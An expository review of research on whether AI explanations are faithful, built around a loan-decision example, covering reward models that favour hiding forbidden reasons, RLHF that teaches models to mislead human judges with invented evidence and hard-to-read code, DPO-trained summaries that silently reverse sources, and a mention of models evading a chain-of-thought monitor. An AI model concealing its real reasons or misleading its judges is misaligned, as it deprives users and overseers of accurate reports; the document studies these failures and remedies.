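Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the program's answer, and that describing its reasoning is not enough. For example, a route drawn on a maze lets anyone confirm that it reaches the exit. But they argue that most tasks don't permit easy verification, whatever form the explanation takes.

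Predicting whether someone will repay a loan is one of these tasks, because nobody can confirm the prediction when the officer has to decide. She can still check the facts behind it. If the program's reason is "no collateral" but the file contains the deeds to a house, she can overrule it at once. If the reason is a pattern of spending that supposedly predicts default, she can confirm the spending but not what it predicts. Explanations are therefore more likely to help her catch errors in the record than errors in the model.

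Fok and Weld also distinguish between judging reliance by its outcome and judging it by the strategy behind it. An officer who accepts a bad recommendation has relied on the program wrongly if judged by outcome. Her strategy may still have been sensible if the program is usually better than she is at cases of that kind, though an applicant wrongly refused is harmed either way. Judged by strategy, some of the overreliance in these studies is reasonable.

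#### Fluent explanations and wrong explanations

Language models make it easy to produce explanations that are fluent but hard to check. As in Bansal's experiments, people can find these explanations persuasive without making much better judgments. GPT-4's explanations made Hong and Roth's volunteers far more confident but barely more accurate, and in the study by Kambhampati's group, chains of thought increased trust in wrong answers as well as right ones. Neither result shows how a loan officer would behave with a real file.

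An incorrect explanation may also do harm after the decision. Baer and colleagues describe an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues in which people classified architectural styles with help from an AI that gave written explanations. Incorrect explanations made people worse at the task, both while they had help and when they later worked alone. A loan officer who reads wrong reasons for a year may likewise learn to look for the wrong things.

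### What dissatisfaction can reveal

Complaints about an explanation are more useful than praise, because people are often right that it is hard to follow or leaves out something they need. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) reports that participants who worked through Lage and colleagues' rules were less satisfied as the rules became more complex.

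People also ignore explanations they find too difficult, so even an accurate explanation may not help them. In experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, people gave up some of their pay to work with an AI whose explanations were easier to understand, which suggests that the difference in effort was real.

Domnich and colleagues studied what satisfaction consists of by analysing 206 people's ratings of 30 explanations, each describing a change that would have led to a different decision. The two best predictors of satisfaction were whether people thought they could make the change and whether they believed it would work. Low ratings were more common when people thought an explanation was too simple or too complex. People with medical training or machine learning experience also showed different patterns of ratings from the rest, so an average across all users could hide the fact that an explanation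 fails one group.

This makes satisfaction a fairly good guide to whether advice seems practical. If applicants complain that they could never find a guarantor, the bank should suggest something else. But applicants can be wrong about whether a change would work. An applicant may be pleased with her letter because she mistakenly believes collateral will get her the loan.

Users are also less reliable judges of what an explanation should include than of whether it is clear. Domnich and colleagues cite a study in which people preferred explanations of everyday events that listed several causes, even when the added causes were not real. If a bank added more reasons to its letters because applicants complained that they lacked detail, it might please applicants while misleading them.

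Separate ratings can show what needs fixing better than a single score. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, even when the highlights were fully correct, fewer than 35% of people thought they seemed complete. The highlights were in fact incomplete, because they showed where to look but not whether to look for a peak or a valley, and more than half of these people never learned to predict the AI well. The low completeness ratings revealed this weakness, which a perfect score for correctness would not have shown.

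A developer can learn more by asking users to do something with an explanation than by asking them to rate it. *Measures for explainable AI* lists several ways to do this, such as having people predict the system's next decision and say why, or explain the system in their own words. A bank could ask a loan applicant what she would have to change to get the loan, instead of whether she found its letter helpful. If she answers "pay off my credit card" when the letter said "provide collateral", the letter is unclear, even if she rated it highly.

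## Training explanations to please: how it makes them misleading

If users' ratings are a poor measure of a system's explanations, publishing them gives a wrong impression of the system, but training the system to earn higher ratings changes the explanations themselves. Anything that raises the ratings becomes more common, whether it is clearer wording, flattery or leaving out an awkward fact.

### Describing a system and persuading a reader

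Herman (2017) distinguished two kinds of explanation in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*. A descriptive explanation matches the system as closely as the explanation's format allows. A persuasive explanation gives up some of that accuracy to suit the recipient's preferences, knowledge or limits. Herman's persuasive category includes simplification. For example, suppose a decision tree that imitates the bank's model has up to 40 questions in a row. If a developer cuts it off after ten so that a loan officer can follow it, the shorter tree is a persuasive explanation.

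Some persuasion in this sense is unavoidable, since nobody can take in 400 factors. It becomes dangerous when the recipient is mistaken about the system, because people understand and trust an explanation more when it matches what they expect. If a loan officer wrongly believes that the model relies mostly on collateral, an explanation about collateral will seem clear and trustworthy to her. Beyond some point, she will rate the explanation highly because it agrees with her mistake.

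Herman expresses this pull as a penalty that a developer could include when choosing an explanation:

C × Σ (uᵢ − eᵢ)²

Here uᵢ is the decision the user expects on application i, eᵢ is the decision the explanation implies, and C, between 0 and 1, is how much she trusts her own judgement over the explanation. If a refusal counts as 1 and an approval as 0, and the expected and implied decisions differ on three applications, the penalty is 3C. Because the penalty is explicit, a developer can see how much it reduces accuracy and limit that effect. When people rate explanations, their expectations can have the same effect without anyone choosing its size.

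Even without training systems on ratings, the whole field may drift towards persuasion if researchers test explanation methods on people, publish the ones that score best and build on those. One safeguard Herman proposes is for the developer to first produce the most accurate explanation the format allows, measure its accuracy without asking users, and then adapt it to the recipient.

Herman's paper presents an argument but no experiment, and it concerns simple models built to explain complex ones. The safeguard is harder to apply to a language model that explains its own answers, because the model may write a persuasive explanation when no descriptive one ever existed to adapt.

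### Why hiding the reason can pay

Suppose two versions of a bank's language model refuse the same application and write the same letter, which gives lack of collateral as the reason. One version did refuse because of the collateral, and the other refused because of the applicant's postcode. A reward model that reads only the application and the letter has to give both the same score. Its score is

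R(x, y)

where x is the application and y is the letter. What drove the decision is not one of the inputs, so the score cannot depend on it.

Besides failing to reward soundness, training can reward misleading explanations when the judge, whether a reward model or a person, penalises certain reasons. In an invented example, a bank trains a model to predict whether applicants will repay and to explain each prediction, but forbids it to use their postcodes. Its predictions are right 90% of the time if it uses the postcode anyway, and 70% if it doesn't. The reward model gives 1 point for a correct prediction and subtracts 0.5 if the explanation cites the postcode as a reason.

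| What the model does | Points for accuracy | Penalty | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the postcode and admits it | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Does not use the postcode | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Uses the postcode and hides it | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

Hidden use earns the most, so training makes it more common. The model doesn't have to intend to deceive anyone.

If the judge always detected hidden use, hidden use would also be penalised 0.5 and earn only 0.4, so the best policy would be not to use the postcode. If the judge detects hidden use with probability d, hidden use earns 0.9 − 0.5d on average. When d is below 0.4, this is more than the 0.7 earned by not using the postcode, so a judge who catches a third of the cases would still reward concealment.

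Even with a better judge, admitting use of the postcode would not score higher than hiding it, as long as the penalty is the same for both. The bank could set a higher penalty for hidden use. If the judge catches half the cases, that penalty would have to exceed 1 point before admitting use scored higher on average. The bank could instead stop penalising admissions, which would remove the reason to hide but leave the model free to use the postcode.

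The argument depends on three conditions: the cue helps the model earn a high score, the judge marks down explanations that admit using it, and the judge cannot see whether the model used it. The numbers are made up, so the argument shows the direction of training's effect but not its size.

### An answer key the model may not use

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, created two situations that meet these conditions. In the first, called Math Book, a language model answers a multiple-choice algebra problem. The prompt includes a "math book" that lists this problem and two others, with solutions to this problem and one of the others. The prompt also contains the instruction "Do not use the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK."

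In the second, called BiasQA, the model chooses a male or female pronoun to fill a gap in a sentence. In one example, a client called a toolmaker after hearing a good review of "___ service and products". The prompt tells the model not to rely on stereotypes about who does which job.

The researchers measured how much the model used each forbidden cue by removing the cue and asking again. They replaced the solution with one to an unrelated problem, and the profession with a neutral word such as "person". A second language model checked whether each explanation contained an admission of using the cue. Its labels matched the researchers' own 95% of the time for algebra but only 79% for pronouns, where it tended to find admissions that were not there.

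The researchers first confirmed that a reward model would penalise admissions of rule-breaking. For 200 algebra problems, they had a language model write a wrong answer, a right answer that admitted using the solutions, and a right answer that did not. The reward model generally scored right answers above wrong ones, but it gave right answers lower scores if they admitted breaking the rule against using the solutions. When the researchers removed the rule from the prompt, right answers scored highly with or without an admission. Hiding the use of the solutions therefore raised the score because the prompt contained the rule and the reward model applied it using only the text of the answer.

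The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, a small assistant model from Meta, which broke the rule even before the researchers modified it. It got 74.8% of the algebra problems right with the solution in the prompt and 56.7% without it, but only 1.6% of its explanations mentioned using the solution.

#### Choosing the best of sixteen

The researchers next had the language model write 16 responses to each question and kept the one a reward model scored highest. This does not train the language model, so any change comes from the reward model's scoring.

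| | One response | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra: right answers with the solution in the prompt | 75.2% | 93.6% |
| Algebra: right answers without it | 56.4% | 78.6% |
| Algebra: explanations that admit using the solution | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Pronouns: stereotyped answers with the profession in the prompt | 56.7% | 72.4% |
| Pronouns: stereotyped answers without it | 49.1% | 51.5% |
| Pronouns: explanations that admit using a stereotype | 23.3% | 30.3% |

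Much of the rise in accuracy from 75.2% to 93.6% was probably legitimate rather than due to more cheating. Accuracy without the solution also rose, by 22 points, because the reward model is fairly good at picking right answers. The advantage from having the solution shrank from 18.8 points to 15.0. Admissions fell from about seven to about four in a test of 254 problems, which could easily be chance.

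The pronoun results are clearer. The profession's effect on stereotyped answers grew from 7.6 points to 20.9, while admissions rose by only 7 points. The researchers also compared answers to each question with and without the cue. They counted an explanation as unfaithful if the answer followed the cue, changed when they removed it, and came with no admission. In both tasks, the share of unfaithful explanations grew as the reward model chose from more responses.

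#### Training on the reward model's choices

For the training experiment, the researchers collected ten responses to each question, paired the one the reward model ranked highest with the one it ranked lowest, and used DPO to adjust the language model towards the higher-ranked response. They repeated this with two reward models.

With the larger reward model, the share of unfaithful explanations rose from 24.8% to 27.2% for algebra and from 13.7% to 20.8% for pronouns. These figures are for a single response, generated by always choosing the most likely next word. The increases were bigger when the researchers took a majority vote of 16 responses, from 27.2% to 33.9% for algebra and from 14.1% to 25.0% for pronouns.

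With the smaller reward model, unfaithful explanations also became more common for algebra, but they became slightly less common for pronouns and fell from 14.1% to 9.8% in the majority vote. Preference training can therefore make explanations less faithful, depending on the reward model and the incentive. The same experiments on an even smaller language model gave broadly similar results.

### Telling the reward model what changed

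Ferreira and colleagues also tried to give the reward model the information it lacked. Their method runs the language model a second time on a version of the question without the cue. If the answer changes, a program adds a statement to the original response saying that the cue was used, such as "I acknowledge that I used the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK." The reward model then scores the response with this statement included, whether or not the original response had already disclosed using the cue.

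They tried two rules for adding the confession. The broad rule adds it whenever the answer changes. The narrow rule adds it only when the answer changes from the one the cue favours, which is the right answer in algebra or the stereotyped pronoun. Because a model's answers also vary by chance, the narrow rule adds fewer false confessions, but it requires knowing which answer the cue favours.

In best-of-16 selection with the larger reward model, the narrow rule removed 41% of the advantage the cue gave in algebra and 71% of its effect on pronouns, while the broad rule removed 9% and 32%. Adding the confession to every response had little effect, so the improvement came from the information, not the wording.

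The table shows the share of unfaithful explanations after DPO with the larger reward model, again taking the most likely next word.

| Training | Algebra | Pronouns |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 24.8% | 13.7% |
| DPO with the ordinary reward model | 27.2% | 20.8% |
| DPO with confessions under the broad rule | 28.3% | 10.7% |
| DPO with confessions under the narrow rule | 23.6% | 12.3% |

The narrow rule only brought the number of unfaithful explanations back to about where it was before training. Across all 16 comparisons, which include those with the smaller reward model, confessions reduced unfaithful explanations in 14.

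The remedy discourages using the cue more than it encourages admitting it. In the invented loan example, adding a confession to a response that hides its use of the cue would lower the reward to 0.4, the same as for a response that admits it, so the model would gain nothing by writing the confession itself. The selection results fit this. Under the narrow rule, the chosen algebra responses used the solution less, but the share that admitted using it stayed at about 2%. After DPO, admissions rose in most comparisons, though not for algebra with the larger reward model.

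A bank that wants its model to ignore postcodes would be satisfied if the model used them less. But the bank would have to know to remove the postcode. It would also have to remove other details that reveal the postcode, such as the name of the applicant's branch, or the second run would give the same answer and the reward model would receive no warning. The researchers acknowledge that good counterfactuals can be hard to write and that they tested the method in only two controlled settings. The benefit was small and inconsistent when they tested the models trained on algebra with programming questions.

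### Wrong answers that people accept

The judge in these experiments was always a program. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training against such a program also makes a model better at misleading people.

The researchers used RLHF to train a model for each of two tasks, then paid people to judge the models' work. In the reading task, the model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The judges were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question and could see the passage. In the programming task, the model wrote a program to solve a problem. The judges were ten students, who had ten minutes per program and could run it on tests of their own.

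The reading task had two versions, each with its own reward model. One reward model was trained on people's judgements of arguments about the same kind of question, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two answers. For programs, the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly relied on a few simple tests.

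| Task | Rise in the share of answers people approved | Wrong answers people accepted, before RLHF | Wrong answers people accepted, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, with judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, with Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more correct than before. In the first version of the reading task, people misjudged 58.5% of the trained model's answers, which is worse than chance. They used the full three minutes for both models, so they were not trying less hard. When checking programs, people spent slightly more time on the trained model's and wrote slightly more tests for them.

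Both reading models invented evidence, but the trained model did so more convincingly. It defended one wrong answer about open-access publishing with made-up statistics, and the person judging it wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct. The trained model's arguments were also more consistent, whereas the untrained model sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other.

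The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so people relied more on their own tests, which its incorrect programs often passed. In one case, its program passed 27% of the full set of tests but all of the tests that people wrote. The untrained model's program passed 58% of the full set, and its layout was clear enough for people to find the error.

Wen and colleagues measured whether people accepted a wrong answer, but did not test whether the argument for it was the model's real reason. Their study is therefore more about plausibility than faithfulness. It still matters for explanations, because a convincing argument for a wrong loan decision would make it harder for a loan officer to catch the mistake.

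### The missing story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, cast serious doubt on the reading results. When they ran the original study's code, the trained model chose the same option about 98% of the time. They then found two faults in how the code handled the passages.

The reward models scored each argument without seeing the passage it was about, so they could not check whether it was right. The model in training was given only the beginning of each passage, at most 482 tokens (words or parts of words), while the full texts averaged about 5,000. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened passages contained enough information to answer the question, and it judged that 88.6% of those in the training examples did not. When the model cannot find the right answer and the reward models cannot recognise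 it, the model can raise its score only by sounding more convincing.

They reran the version that used the general reward model, but made three changes. They gave both the model and its judge the full passage, switched to a newer language model because it could read longer texts, and required the model to reason before answering instead of afterwards. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original study.

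Another run kept the newer model and the reasoning but went back to cutting the passages. Accuracy then stayed close to chance, so the full text mattered. But Chandna and colleagues defined reward hacking here as accuracy falling while the score rose, and that did not happen. In their summary, they blame the original result entirely on the missing text. This run makes that harder to accept, because changing the model or the prompt was enough to stop the fall in accuracy. Their definition is also narrow, since more persuasive arguments could mislead people even if accuracy stayed the same.

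The critique has other gaps, which its authors mostly acknowledge. They reran only one of the three experiments, and only once, because each run needed eight expensive processors for about three days. They did not repeat the study with people. The model is still wrong 28% of the time, and nobody knows whether training made those wrong answers more convincing. The code for the programming experiment had a milder form of the same fault. It cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. These limits may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if they explained most of the programming result.

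The original researchers replied to Chandna and colleagues that the missing information was part of the design, because real judges have limited time and cannot check every answer against a long text. This is true of many judges, but the paper had described its training as standard and had not mentioned that the reward models never saw the passages. Judges' limited time also doesn't explain why the model itself should see so little of the text.

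Chandna and colleagues doubt that this study shows how strongly ordinary RLHF pushes models to mislead people, though they do not dispute the general worry that training on human feedback creates incentives to do so. The programming result is still reasonable evidence that this can happen, but the reading figures should not be used to estimate how often it does.

The faulty experiment still resembles the problem of judging whether an explanation is sound, because in both cases the judge lacks the information it needs. The critics could fix their experiment by supplying the passage, but no document contains the real reason behind a model's decision. Somebody has to test the model, as Ferreira and colleagues did by removing the cue, and give the judge the result.

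Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. Those models became more accurate and, when wrong, misled people far less often. Both papers therefore suggest that what the judge knows strongly influences whether training produces better answers or only more convincing ones.

### Summaries that change what the source says

A third line of evidence comes from *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026), which studies whether a model's summary is faithful to its source text, not whether an explanation is faithful to the model's own reasons. It is still relevant because it follows models through preference training and finds that they change what they report without telling the reader.

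The researchers wrote 940 pairs of short documents in the style of institutional reports. The two documents in a pair were the same except for one claim, which agreed with what models believe in one version and contradicted it in the other. The measure is

FaithGap = share of faithful summaries when the model agrees − share of faithful summaries when it disagrees

A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim as written, even if the model added a separate note saying the claim was false. A model could therefore object openly without losing marks.

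Every model with preference training had a gap, and in those with intermediate versions available, most of it appeared at the DPO stage. The table gives the gap in percentage points after the model had learned to imitate example answers and after DPO.

| Model | After imitation | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 |

The kind of failure also changed after DPO. When documents on safety topics, such as health misinformation, contradicted the beliefs of Tulu 3 70B, the share of summaries that stated the opposite of the source without warning rose from 6.2% to 46.9%. The share that merely softened the claim, which a careful reader might notice, rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%.

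Zahraei and colleagues suspect that models learn this from DPO because its training pairs mark faithful reports of harmful claims as the worse answer. When they rebuilt the pairs so that the faithful summary was the preferred answer, the gap fell from 21.6 points to 10.7, so the preferences seem to account for about half of it. Removing safety examples from training also made summaries on safety topics more faithful.

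However, the reward model for Tulu 3 preferred the faithful summary to the altered one in 78.6% of pairs on safety topics and 97.4% on matters of opinion, although another way of pairing the summaries gave a different result. The researchers also say that they cannot separate the effect of DPO from the effect of the preferences used in training, because another method using the same preferences might have had the same effect.

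The artificial documents probably exaggerate how often models reverse a claim, which is the most alarming failure. When the researchers gave seven models 328 real posts containing health misinformation, only 2 of 4,592 responses reversed the claim. The models still altered the posts fairly often, mostly by softening them. The difference may be because the real posts were less assertive than the institutional reports.

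Suppose a bank's model summarises an applicant's letter for the officer reviewing the refusal of her application. If she writes that the bank has lost the deeds to her house and the model summarises this as her having no house, the officer may reject a valid complaint. But the officer can compare the summary with the letter. If the model explains the refusal as "no collateral", neither the officer nor the applicant can compare that explanation with the model's reason in the same way, so a similar error would be harder to catch.

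### From experiments to deployed models

The incentive to hide a forbidden reason follows from how text-only judges work, and Ferreira and colleagues showed that it can affect a model's behaviour. But they tested language models with at most 8 billion parameters, using obvious cues and an explicit rule against relying on them. Commercial developers use larger models and more varied training, so the effect may differ in size or direction. In other experiments that Ferreira and colleagues cite, models trained with a program monitoring their chains of thought learned to write chains of thought that misled the program.

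Many released models leave cues that changed their answers out of their explanations, as Young found in tests of 12 reasoning models. Such tests don't show what caused the omissions. Llama 3.1 8B rarely mentioned using the algebra solutions even before Ferreira and colleagues applied any reward model of their own, so not every unfaithful explanation results from the final round of training. To isolate the effect of preference training, researchers need versions of a model from before and after it. Zahraei and colleagues had these for Tulu 3 and OLMo 3, but not for Claude or GPT-4o.

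Whose preferences the developer uses also matters. Developers of language models often pay people to compare answers, and can give them instructions, time and reference material. Chandna and colleagues distinguish this from training on ordinary users' feedback, which they say has already led production systems to mislead people. Users are usually less able to check an answer than paid judges who have the source in front of them, and may have more reason to prefer a pleasant one.

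A bank that trained its letter-writing model on applicants' ratings would be using this second kind of feedback. Applicants would probably object to a letter saying that their postcodes were used, and they could not tell whether postcodes were also the real reason behind a letter about collateral. If postcodes also helped the model predict who would repay, and the bank rewarded accurate predictions, all three conditions for rewarding concealment would be met. None of the published experiments covered here measures how often such a model would mislead applicants, but the bank would not learn of it from their ratings.

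## Ways to train and build explanations that state the real reason

Developers have tried three main ways to make explanations more truthful. They test a model and reward explanations that match the results, build systems whose decisions follow from written rules, or stop grading a model's written reasoning.

### Rewarding a model for naming what changed its answer

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, reward a language model for mentioning a detail if the detail changed its answer, and for leaving it out if it did not. In their example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model has to say whether the motive was to help or to take credit. Suppose it answers "to help", but switches to "to take credit" when the researchers insert a word so that Jordan "secretly" stays late. Its explanation should then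 mention the secrecy. The reward for each explanation is

r = 1 if M = I, and 0 otherwise

where I is 1 if the insertion changed the answer and M is 1 if the explanation mentions the insertion.

The researchers can't write the correct explanations for this task in advance, because a word that influences one model may not influence another, or even the same model after more training. They therefore have to run each model with and without the inserted word to find out what its explanation should contain.

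This reward removes the incentive to hide a forbidden reason. If a bank's model refuses an applicant only when its input includes her postcode, a letter that mentions the postcode scores 1 and one that mentions only collateral scores 0. A judge that read only the letters might well have preferred the one about collateral.

But a model can also earn a high reward by never mentioning a detail that rarely matters. If the postcode changes 5 decisions in 100, a model that never mentions it is right 95 times. Cheah and colleagues therefore used equal numbers of insertions that did and did not change the answer, so that a model that always or never mentioned them would earn only half the possible reward.

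The experiments used two kinds of insertion, neutral words and opinions such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", on two models with about 8 billion parameters. The model wrote 16 explanations for each question, and training pushed it towards the ones that scored higher than the rest. The measure of success was the correlation between M and I, which is 0 when mentions are unrelated to influence and 1 when they match it perfectly. The correlation started near 0 and, after training on neutral words, reached 0.54 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.40 for Qwen3-8B.

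The scores for opinions were higher, at 0.66 and 0.61, but they are harder to trust because the paper gives identical figures for a different kind of training, and one pair may be a copying error. In that other training, the models only had to say "yes" or "no" when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. They learned to detect influential words fairly well but still failed to mention them when asked to explain an answer.

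The trained models also did better on kinds of question that were not in their training. The improvement transferred much less between kinds of influence. Llama, trained only on neutral words, reached a correlation of 0.18 on opinions, and Qwen showed no such transfer. A bank that trained its model to disclose the effect of postcodes could not assume that the model would also disclose the effect of applicants' names.

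The main weakness is that Cheah and colleagues worked out which insertions mattered before training and did not update these targets as the model changed, so some must have gone out of date. They acknowledge that the scores may have risen partly because the model's answers drifted towards the old targets. They did not measure this drift or check whether the models became worse at the tasks.

Their test for mentions is also crude because it matches forms of the inserted word. It would miss a paraphrase, and could count an explanation that names the word only to deny that it mattered. The trained models wrote shorter explanations, especially when they left the insertion out. The researchers interpret this as caution, since a model that writes less is less likely to mention the wrong thing. An applicant might therefore get a letter that is more accurate but less informative.

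### How far the training carries over

An earlier study looked more closely at whether a model that learns to explain itself in one way gets better at others. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, began by estimating how much each word in a text contributed to a model's answer. They covered up one word at a time and measured

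influence of a word = probability of the answer − probability of the answer with the word covered

For example, covering "hate" in "I hate waking up early" might make the model much less likely to judge the sentence negative. The researchers then trained the model to give the most influential word as its explanation. Other versions of the model learned to repeat the sentence with that word blanked out, or to replace the word so that the answer would change. An explanation passed the test if the model's answer changed when the researchers made the change it indicated.

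The table shows how often explanations passed for the larger of two models, which had 13 billion parameters, when it judged whether short posts were positive or negative.

| What the model had to do | Before training | After training | Examples it learned from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the most important word | 14.0% | 25.5% | 30.4% |
| Blank it out | 11.0% | 20.4% | 30.4% |
| Change a word to reverse the answer | 30.3% | 59.5% | 43.5% |

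The pass rate rose in 15 of the 18 combinations of two models, three tasks and three kinds of explanation. Training the models on correct answers to the tasks did not have this effect, so the improvement came from the explanations.

Even the examples used for training usually failed the test, because the text that remains after removing a single word often still supports the same answer. Similarly, the refused applicant who lost 35 points for collateral and another 35 for debts would still be refused if only one of those losses were removed.

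Learning one kind of explanation often helped with the others. Models trained to name important words also became better at editing them, although the two tasks look quite different. Only the models trained to name words improved reliably on unfamiliar tasks, and the gains were small. Training on short posts raised the pass rate by 7 percentage points for judging whether one sentence follows from another, and by 4 points for sorting news by topic. Doi and colleagues did not test whether the training helped people understand the models better.

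### Training one model to explain another

A developer can also train a separate model to explain. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for reward models, which score answers without giving reasons. The explainer takes two answers to the same request, along with which one the reward model scored higher, and proposes a possible reason, such as that the reward model favours answers that set out a process in ordered steps.

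Another language model then rewrites both answers. It adds ordered steps to the lower-scoring answer and removes them from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as it can. The explanation passes both tests if the lower score rises and the higher score falls. The researchers used DPO to train the explainer to prefer explanations that passed over equally plausible ones that failed.

In the best case, this raised the share of explanations that passed in both directions from 32% to 48%. GPT-4o, which had written the examples for the explainer's initial training, scored 36% on the same reward model. Across nine combinations of explainer and reward model, the trained explainers scored between 38% and 48%, so more than half of their explanations still failed.

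The same explanations were much better at predicting which answer the reward model had preferred, and were right 92% of the time in the best case. A reason can therefore predict a model's choices well without causing them. For example, longer answers might contain more ordered steps, and the reward model might be responding to length. Some failures may also come from the rewriting, which can change more than it should.

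A separate explainer describes another system's reasons, so it cannot hide its own. It could explain a bank's lending model even if that model produces only a number. It can also help address the cause of misleading explanations. One team used its explainer to find that a reward model favoured padding, polished phrasing and precise-sounding statements of uncertainty. The team then trained the reward model on examples in which the worse answer had these features. The model's score on a test of resistance to such features rose from 70% to 79%, compared with 76% after the same amount of ordinary extra training.

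### A faithfulness reward that did nothing

Cheah and colleagues reward a model for reporting what influenced its answer. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) tried to reward a different kind of faithfulness, in which the model's decision depends on its chain of thought, and found no measurable benefit.

Their model, Qwen3-8B, followed a group conversation and repeatedly decided whether to speak or stay silent. At about 13% of the decision points it should have spoken, for instance to correct a wrong deadline. The reward was

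r = C × (1 + 0.3D)

where C is 1 if the decision was right and 0 if it was wrong. D is 1 if the model decided differently when the researchers cut its reasoning short. A correct decision that seemed to depend on the whole chain of thought therefore earned 1.3, and any other correct decision earned 1.

The table compares the original model with versions trained on accuracy alone and on the full reward. The second column scores how well a model handles speaking and staying silent, with equal weight on each and 1 as a perfect score. The third shows how often the reason in the model's text matched the correct reason for speaking, such as correcting a fact or defining a term.

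| Model | Quality of decisions | Stated reason was the correct one |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.536 | 37.8% |
| Trained on accuracy | 0.520 | 42.5% |
| Trained on accuracy and dependence | 0.549 | 47.4% |

The differences in decision quality were no larger than those between repeated runs of the same training. The stated reasons became more accurate, but a reason that fits the conversation better is not necessarily the one that led to the model's decision. The researchers' other tests found little change in faithfulness, and the dependence that the reward was meant to increase did not rise.

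Mendi and Bent think the problem comes partly from how they measured dependence. With its reasoning switched off, this model speaks at almost every opportunity. Cutting the reasoning short therefore makes it more likely to speak, whatever the missing text contained. When they replaced the missing text with meaningless filler of the same length, even more decisions changed.

A bank could make the same mistake with a loan officer. Suppose it requires her to write a page of notes before each decision, then tests whether the notes matter by removing half of the page. If she refuses every applicant whenever her notes are incomplete, her decisions will seem to depend on the notes even if she never reads them.

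A model could therefore earn the bonus by depending on the presence of reasoning text and not on its content. The experiment did not show a model doing this, since the measure never improved, but it shows how a developer could reward the wrong thing. A better reward would compare the real reasoning with filler. When the researchers made that comparison, the first half of the model's own reasoning moved its decisions back towards those it had made with the full text, so the content had some influence.

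The training method may have contributed too. The model learns by comparing eight attempts at the same decision. If all eight are wrong in the same way, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing, so it cannot correct its most confident mistakes.

### Deriving the decision from written rules

A program that applies explicit rules can record how it reached a decision, so it does not need to learn to report its reasons. *Why Not?* (Khan, 2026) applies this idea to satellites that photograph the Earth. Customers order images, and a program called a solver chooses which orders to fulfil, following rules about storage, timing and contact with ground stations. When it rejects an order, the operator may want to know why.

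To find out, the system adds a requirement that the schedule include the rejected order. If no schedule can then satisfy all the rules, it removes the rules one at a time. If a schedule is still impossible without a certain rule, the system discards that rule. If a schedule becomes possible, it puts the rule back. The rules left at the end form a certificate, which should have three properties:

- soundness: every rule it cites is in the solver's model and helps to make the order impossible;
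- minimality: no smaller selection of these rules would rule the order out;
- completeness: together, the cited rules are enough to rule it out.

Sometimes the order would fit, but the solver leaves it out because a schedule with other orders has more value. The system then reports which orders it would have to drop to include this one and how much value the schedule would lose.

Khan tested this on three satellites and ten orders. The solver scheduled one order, rejected two in favour of more valuable ones and found seven impossible. The seven certificates listed 15 rules in total, and all 15 passed the checks. When Khan fixed the problems identified in the certificates, all seven orders became possible. Each certificate listed at most three rules, so it was short enough for a person to take in.

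For comparison, Khan wrote a program that looked for likely obstacles in the finished schedule, without access to the solver's rules. For two of the seven orders, it gave both a missing ground-station contact and a lack of storage as reasons, although the lack of storage was enough to rule them out. An operator who believed it might have paid for a contact when the order would still have been ruled out.

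For three others, it gave one obstacle when there were two. One type of satellite could not send its images down, and the other had no room to store them. Khan considers this the more serious error and warns that incomplete explanations lead people to make changes that have no effect. In these cases, however, removing either obstacle would have made the order possible, so the incomplete explanation still identified a change that would work, though it could have left out a cheaper one.

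The applicant with two deductions of 35 shows a danger in certificates. Suppose a system ignores her facts one at a time and checks whether she could then be approved. It first ignores her lack of collateral, finds that her debts still keep her at 65, which is too low, and leaves collateral out of the explanation. It then ignores her debts too, finds that she could pass, and so keeps debts in the explanation. Her certificate names only her debts. If the system had tested her debts first, it would have named only her lack of collateral. Either one is a true and sufficient reason for the refusal, but if she fixed that one alone, she would be refused again.

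Khan therefore treats "What would I have to change?" as a separate question. The answer is the cheapest set of changes that would make the order possible, and the system solves the whole schedule again to confirm that they work. The experiment tested simpler corrections based on the certificates, not the full search for the cheapest change. It used a single case that Khan designed to bring out these problems, and no operators took part.

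### Applying the method to ordinary language

Satellite schedules already consist of numbers and rules, but medical records and the entry criteria for clinical trials are written in ordinary language and have to be translated before a solver can use them. VERDICT, a system described in *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), uses a language model to translate them and solvers to make the decision.

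1. **Translate the criteria.** The language model turns the trial's entry criteria into conditions joined by logic, such as a diagnosis, a laboratory value or a date.
2. **Look up the patient.** It searches her record for each condition and marks the result as observed, assumed under a stated policy, or unknown.
3. **Decide.** A solver checks whether the facts and assumptions are compatible with the criteria.
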